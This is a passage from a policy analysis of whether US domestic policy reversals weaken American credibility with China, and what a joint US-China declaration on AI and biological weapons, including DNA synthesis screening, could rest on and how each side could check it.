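Research on treaties suggests that it matters whether the revoked rules were part of an agreement. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, notes that scholars disagree about whether leaving a treaty harms later cooperation. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt argues that it does, because the other members ratify fewer agreements with the departing country afterwards. He attributes this to their own experience of the withdrawal, which would explain why countries react so differently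 to the same event. China had no comparable experience in 2025, since none of the revoked rules was part of an agreement with it.

Domestic decisions can still affect a leader's reputation abroad. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 air traffic controllers for striking, and an aide to a leading Democrat reported that Soviet officials were impressed. Goldfien and colleagues tested this kind of effect in June 2021 with 1,878 people. Each person read about five leaders of a fictional country, Arcadia, and judged whether each leader would send the navy to a disputed sea if the United States blockaded it.

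| What the leader had done | Increase in the share who thought the leader likely to use force |
|---|---|
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 points |
| Taken power in a violent coup | 11 points |
| Used force against protesters | 24 points |
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |

A smaller follow-up in January 2022 asked 486 people about a future Chinese leader. A crackdown on protesters again affected expectations, but only about two-thirds as much as standing firm in an earlier crisis did.

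Goldfien and colleagues argue that a domestic choice reveals more when the leader cares a lot about it and when its costs resemble those of war. If promises work similarly, a domestic reversal should worry a foreign partner most when the pressure that caused it would also threaten the promise made to that partner.

By that test, the revocation of Biden's AI order is the most worrying American reversal. Trump objected to the burden on AI companies and feared losing the lead in AI, and both concerns would also apply to a promise to China that restricted those companies. The changes to the rules on DNA orders are less worrying. Trump's May 2025 order only called for replacing the old framework, and the policy that the White House issued in November 2026, 15 months late, is stricter. It will not fully apply until October 2027.

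A leader can also gain one kind of reputation while losing another. A president who cancels his predecessor's policies on his first day may seem more determined in a crisis but less dependable as a partner in a long agreement. None of these experiments measured both effects.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the two kinds of event should have different effects. The numbers in this example are invented.

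Suppose China starts out 70% confident that the United States is a reliable partner. It then sees an American president reverse a domestic rule. China thinks a reliable partner would do this with a probability of 0.6, since governments change policy after elections, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.8. Its new level of confidence is:

(0.70 × 0.6) ÷ (0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.42 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.64

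Now suppose that the president breaks an international pledge instead. China thinks a reliable partner would do this with a probability of only 0.1, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.6:

(0.70 × 0.1) ÷ (0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.6) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28

The domestic reversal barely changes China's view of US reliability, because reliable and unreliable partners would both probably have done it. The broken pledge is six times as likely to come from an unreliable partner as from a reliable one. The table also includes two other assumptions about the domestic reversal.

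| Event | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | China's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic reversal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Domestic reversal that China thought equally likely from either kind of partner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Domestic reversal that China thought less normal for a reliable partner | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Broken international pledge | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

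With the original numbers, six or seven separate domestic reversals would damage US credibility as much as one broken pledge. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders in January 2025, but China could not count each revocation as separate evidence, because they all came from one decision to undo a predecessor's work.

China might trust the president's intentions and still doubt that the United States could deliver, but the example treats reliability as a single quality. For a promise that American companies will screen DNA orders, the reversals are stronger evidence about the ability to deliver than about intentions, because they show how quickly the rules behind such a promise can change.

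### What Chinese officials and scholars say

China's oldest complaint about American reliability on biological weapons is the US rejection of the draft verification protocol in 2001. In its 2026 summary of the BWC, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs regrets that the talks failed but does not name the United States. Its spokesmen have been blunter. In March 2022, Zhao Lijian accused the United States of being the only country blocking verification, while also promoting Russian claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine.

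The United States had never accepted the protocol, so it did not break a promise in 2001. China's complaint also can't be a result of the 2025 revocations, which came more than two decades later. But the complaint suggests that China would find verification convincing, since China has told a BWC working group that verification would also build mutual trust. A government that wants inspections to create trust may not be much reassured by another country's domestic law, even a statute. American doubts about China's compliance also suggest that domestic law may not be enough to reassure another country.

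The scholars commenting on the 2026 summits were more concerned with American politics. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that relations must not be "held hostage by domestic politics", and warned that anti-China feeling could return in Washington. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in the same article that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last longer.

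Sun and Wang seem to want arrangements that would outlast the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. That fits the theory that reputations belong to leaders, since a partner that trusted the United States as a country would worry less about who was president. On a related practical point, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators are now coordinating the AI talks, and explains that their channel is relatively stable and frequently used.

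None of these scholars mentioned the 2025 revocations in the comments quoted. They were mostly answering journalists' questions about summits, so their silence is only weak evidence that the revocations did not matter to them. Chinese officials may also have discussed the revocations elsewhere. The closest to a direct criticism is the CCTV post that challenged Washington to prove its rules on its own AI companies, which was not about biology.

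China may also have had mixed feelings about the revocations. Biden's AI order told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, a measure aimed largely at China. China therefore had some reason to be glad when Trump revoked the order. Trump's order on biological research names China as a country of concern, so Chinese objections to it might have nothing to do with how long American rules last.

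Other Chinese commentary explains American behaviour through power and interests, much as Press would expect. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected more American restrictions on Chinese AI. Trump made a similar argument about China after the summit, saying it wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

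After the November 2026 midterms, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the elections would probably not change China's assessment of the United States. She said Beijing would face more uncertainty, but "that uncertainty is not unlimited".

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held one round of AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

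At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement and said the two countries needed to work together on governing AI. He set no conditions and did not mention American domestic rules. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

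Another abrupt change in American AI policy did not stop diplomacy with China. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two new models from the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic withdrew them. The government later lifted the restriction on one. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback to stable American governance of AI. In July, however, the US and China were planning to hold the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

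At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Each government issued its own text, and the two differ slightly on timing. ChinaTechNews quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place "by" November and China as saying "in" November.

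Trump was cautious about what the United States would share. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said of American AI, according to CBS News.

By November the channel had made little visible progress. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, The Straits Times wrote that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, which sounds weaker than the September announcements. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month.

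Neither government has explained how it would carry out or monitor the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). No AI agreement had emerged from Miami by early December.

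### What China's willingness to talk shows

The talks show that the American reversals did not stop Beijing from dealing with Washington on AI. China kept talking even during a new dispute. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced measures to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, and Xi met Trump on 19 November.

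But agreeing to any of this did not require China to trust the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should be an exchange of information in which neither side gives something up in return for the other's promise. China would lose little if the United States walked away from such talks. An incident channel can even be more useful with an unpredictable partner. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other little.

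The terms of a deal are better evidence of trust than the decision to hold talks, and US-China trade agreements give some idea of what terms China will accept. In November China suspended some of its tariffs on American goods for only two months. It also tied larger purchases of American farm products to tariff cuts by both sides, according to VOA. Terms like these would let China quickly notice and respond if the United States failed to deliver. But short deadlines also give both sides leverage, so they don't prove that China distrusts the United States, much less that the biosecurity reversals are the reason.

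China might also have offered more if the reversals had never happened, but outsiders would find that hard to see. A loss of credibility would be clearer if Chinese negotiators cited the revocations as a reason to refuse a specific American promise, or insisted that Congress approve it first. The talks have not publicly reached that point, because neither government is known to have proposed a declaration on AI and biological weapons.

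## What could a matching declaration rest on?

A promise not to develop biological weapons could rest on a treaty and national laws already in force. Neither country has a national statute to support a promise about DNA orders, so the two governments would do better to promise a result and to warn each other before changing the rules that produce it. None of the legal options would let one government find out whether the other had a secret weapons programme.

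### What American and Chinese experts have already asked for

The closest thing to a draft declaration is the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Chinese non-governmental organisation. It grew out of unofficial talks between experts, known as a "Track II" dialogue, in Beijing in November 2025. NTI says the two organisations plan to continue these talks.

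Their statement makes seven requests of "the international community". Four are for cooperation against misuse of biology by non-state actors, joint assessments of new risks, technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology, and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. The other three are for jointly written standards on overseeing dual-use research, measures to prevent the creation of mirror life, and training for the next generation of specialists.

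Governments can do most of this without new legislation, including holding joint assessments and training specialists, but the request on DNA orders depends on domestic law. It asks governments to "pursue" mandatory screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which lets each country choose between a statute, a regulation and a funding condition. The wording would also let a government claim for years to be pursuing a mandate without adopting one.

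The statement does not mention state weapons programmes. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, because each government has accused or questioned the other over its military research. As a result, the experts have offered wording for a promise about private conduct, but none for a promise by the governments to restrain their own weapons work.

Unofficial talks have contributed to official ones before. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 with helping to prepare the 2024 government talks in Geneva.

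### Restating duties that already exist

In the simplest declaration, each government would restate its duties under the BWC and cite the domestic ban that supports them (section 175 in the United States and Article 61 in China). A new president cannot revoke the treaty or section 175 by executive order. The two governments could also state publicly that the ban covers agents designed with AI. The treaty's wording already implies this, but a shared reading would make it harder for either government to argue otherwise later.

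Either country can leave the BWC on three months' notice. An American president could probably do so without asking Congress, as earlier presidents did with arms control treaties, but Section 175 would still apply. In China, the NPC Standing Committee decides whether to leave a treaty, and it would have to amend the Biosecurity Law separately to remove Article 61.

Restating old duties is very easy, which is the main reason to doubt its value. A government that was already breaking the BWC could easily sign. American doubts about China concern military research, which the Biosecurity Law leaves to the armed forces' own rules. A new statement would not open any laboratory to inspection.

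### Promising a result instead of a named rule

A declaration by the two governments in early 2025 that named the American framework on DNA orders would have referred to an abandoned document by November 2026. NSTM-6, the policy that replaced the framework, may not last long in its current form either, because it calls for a review at least every four years, as NTI notes.

Technology also makes named rules outdated. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening only gene-length orders is now inadequate because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA. The three work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, but they accept that screening itself could become less effective than they had hoped. A declaration that fixed the screening threshold at 200 nucleotides, or even 50, could therefore commit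 both governments to a poor safeguard.

The two governments could instead promise what the rules should achieve. They could measure this against Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. NIST is due to run tests of this kind under NSTM-6. China would need to give a similar job to one of its own agencies, and the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a realistic test.

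An average success rate can obscure the suppliers that matter most. With more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, a 90% rate could still leave about 70 that an attacker might use. A government could also let its purchasing rule lapse and claim that suppliers were still screening voluntarily. Its partner could not disprove this without test results, so any commitment to a result needs to include a duty to report the evidence.

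### Promising notice before a change

Each government could promise to give the other, say, 90 days' notice before it revokes, suspends or replaces a relevant rule, and to explain what will apply in the meantime. Such an explanation would have been useful after May 2025, when American laboratories had to work out for themselves whether the 2024 framework on DNA orders still applied.

China already gives some notice of changes to its laws. In May 2026 it released annual legislative plans for the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). But these plans do not cover every ministry rule, and the Standing Committee can act faster in an emergency.

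Relevant changes can also be hard to spot in either country. Wu Zeng, a deputy justice minister, said that China had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven batches in recent years. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a single line. With a duty to notify, neither government would have to find the other's changes itself.

The main drawback is that a president could not act as quickly or as secretly. With a 90-day notice rule, Trump could not have revoked Biden's AI order before 20 April 2025 without breaking a promise to China. A new president would probably resent this, especially if he had campaigned on acting on his first day. The outgoing administration could not give notice for him, because it would not know for certain what he would do.

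The promise of notice is only a political commitment, so a president could ignore it. It would also not cover changes made without a document, such as an agency ceasing to check its grantees' purchases. Still, a breach would be easy to see and date, which is rarely true of breaches of promises about biology.

### Legislating first

The United States could wait to promise universal DNA screening until Congress requires it. A later president could then weaken enforcement but could not end the requirement by signing an order.

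Waiting for a US screening law would delay the declaration, and given how earlier screening bills have fared, Congress may never pass one. China would also have to go through its own lawmaking process. *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a review from Tianjin University, found that no country's law yet expressly required suppliers to screen orders and customers.

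Evidence from China suggests that an American law would do less to spread screening to Chinese companies than some supporters expect. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that such a law would lead Chinese companies that want American customers to screen. But *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) reports from a survey of the Chinese industry that suppliers apply high standards to international orders and low standards to domestic ones. They could satisfy an American law by screening orders from the United States carefully and treating orders from Chinese customers as before.

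### A supporting resolution of Congress

A resolution would be quicker to pass than a law. Congress could declare its support for a promise after the president had made it, without writing any rules for suppliers. A simple or concurrent resolution does not need the president's signature and has no legal force. But if many members of both parties voted for it, China would have some reason to expect the next president to keep the promise.

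The vote in Congress could fail or pass only along party lines, and either result would publicly show that the US promise is weak. Members could also add complaints about China that would make the text unacceptable to Beijing. The NPC Standing Committee could pass a matching resolution, but it has no opposition party, so Washington would learn less from its vote about how firm China's promise is.

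Congress could give the principle legal force by putting it into the annual defence act, as it did with human control of nuclear weapons in December 2024, but that would take more negotiation.

### Regular technical exchange

Regular meetings between government experts could make a promise more credible, though not more binding. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to include methods for testing models that might help someone make biological weapons. They want the two sides to meet often and perhaps commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

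One precedent is the Cold War, when American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. The comparison is limited because a missile silo is visible from space, while a biological weapons laboratory may look like any other laboratory.

In an exchange between experts, those who explain exactly how they test a model for dangerous biological knowledge may reveal some of that knowledge, or expose weaknesses in their own country's models. Either side can also easily cancel the exchange during a quarrel. Each side chooses what to show, and even an honest presentation about testing chatbots does not rule out a hidden weapons programme.

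### Two sample promises

The two promises below are illustrations. Neither government has proposed them.

- **Illustration 1, on weapons:** "Our government will not develop, produce or acquire biological weapons, with or without artificial intelligence."
- **Illustration 2, on DNA:** "Laboratories that receive our government's money will buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers."

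The second is narrower than what NTI and CACDA requested, because it covers some buyers instead of all suppliers. For the United States, it is also close to what NSTM-6 already requires. That may help politically. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, but this promise would only repeat a rule from his own administration.

The table shows what would happen to each promise after three events.

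| Event | Promise | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new US president revokes Executive Order 14292 and NSTM-6 | Weapons | No change: the BWC and section 175 still apply | No change |
| | DNA | New grants need not include the rule; existing grants may keep it until they end | No legal change, but China could say that the American promise had lapsed |
| Congress requires all suppliers to US customers to screen | Weapons | No change | No change |
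| | DNA | The promise survives a later revocation | Chinese suppliers must screen American orders; Chinese laboratories have no new duty |
| The NPC Standing Committee amends the Biosecurity Law | Weapons | No change | Removing Article 61 would leave the BWC; extending it expressly to the armed forces would strengthen the promise |
| | DNA | No change | An amendment could create a screening duty for the first time |

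The weapons promise survives all three events because it does not depend on an executive order in either country.

The DNA promise is fragile on the American side until Congress acts. A revocation would leave some American purchasing rules in place, because some public universities also follow state rules. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies*, the University of California and California State University help buyers comply with guidance under a California law by listing suppliers that meet an industry group's criteria. But a president could not base a promise to China on one state's list.

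Even if it lasted, the promise would not cover research without federal funding, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates at 25% of American human pathogen research.

### Where China has no rule to match

China has no known purchasing rule equivalent to NSTM-6, so it could not keep the second promise just by leaving its law unchanged. It would have to define adequate screening, decide which suppliers meet that definition, and add a purchasing condition to state research grants. None of these steps clearly requires an amendment to the Biosecurity Law. Wang and colleagues argue that screening could help institutions carry out duties they already have under that law, such as identifying risks in their own work.

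Current practice falls far short of the promise. Zhang's survey found that Chinese suppliers use different software and thresholds, and that some update their databases only once a year. Suppliers also rely too much on who the customer is when deciding whether to fill an order. Profit margins are very low, and the industry worries about what a mandate would cost. Orders from a Chinese government laboratory would currently get the weaker checks applied to domestic customers.

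China is also unlikely to adopt the US standard. Wang and colleagues object that screening systems built on the 2024 US framework check customers against US lists of restricted people and organisations. US export controls could therefore cut off a Chinese laboratory's access to DNA. They want China to build its own system and help write international standards. Under their approach, the two governments could make identically worded promises to screen while each decided for itself what "screen" meant.

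A shared list of approved suppliers would face resistance in Washington as well. The White House budget office is due to publish its first list of Chinese "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, and Congress has kept pressing for restrictions on the sector, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). A Chinese supplier could pass every screening test and still be unacceptable to the US government.

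### What each government could check

Compliance with the weapons promise could not be observed, whether the promise rested on a treaty, a statute or a resolution of Congress. Goldsmith (the AI governance specialist in Sydney, not the American law professor) points out in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that legitimate medical and pharmaceutical research can disguise weapons work. Notice would reveal changes to published rules, but no government would give notice of a secret programme. Technical exchange might help experts spot something odd, such as a research group that suddenly stopped publishing, but that would not be enough to verify compliance.

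The DNA promise is easier to check, because suppliers take orders from outsiders. A government could have testers order harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences and record which suppliers caught them. Foreign testers would get a misleading result in China if suppliers checked international orders more carefully than domestic ones, so Chinese testers would have to place the orders and share the results. Customer records would be harder to share, because Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether Chinese data rules would require a security assessment before order data left the country.

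There is too little public information to replace testing. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the world's known suppliers. Some of this information is withheld deliberately. Joshua and colleagues would limit what governments disclose to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. The two governments could publish only national totals and exchange more detailed results in confidence, but each would then have to trust the other's testers.

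AI models are easier to examine when developers release them for download, as most leading Chinese developers do. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The evaluators did not need an inspection agreement with Beijing, so a promise that each country's public models will refuse such requests would be unusually easy to check, but it would not cover models that a military keeps to itself.
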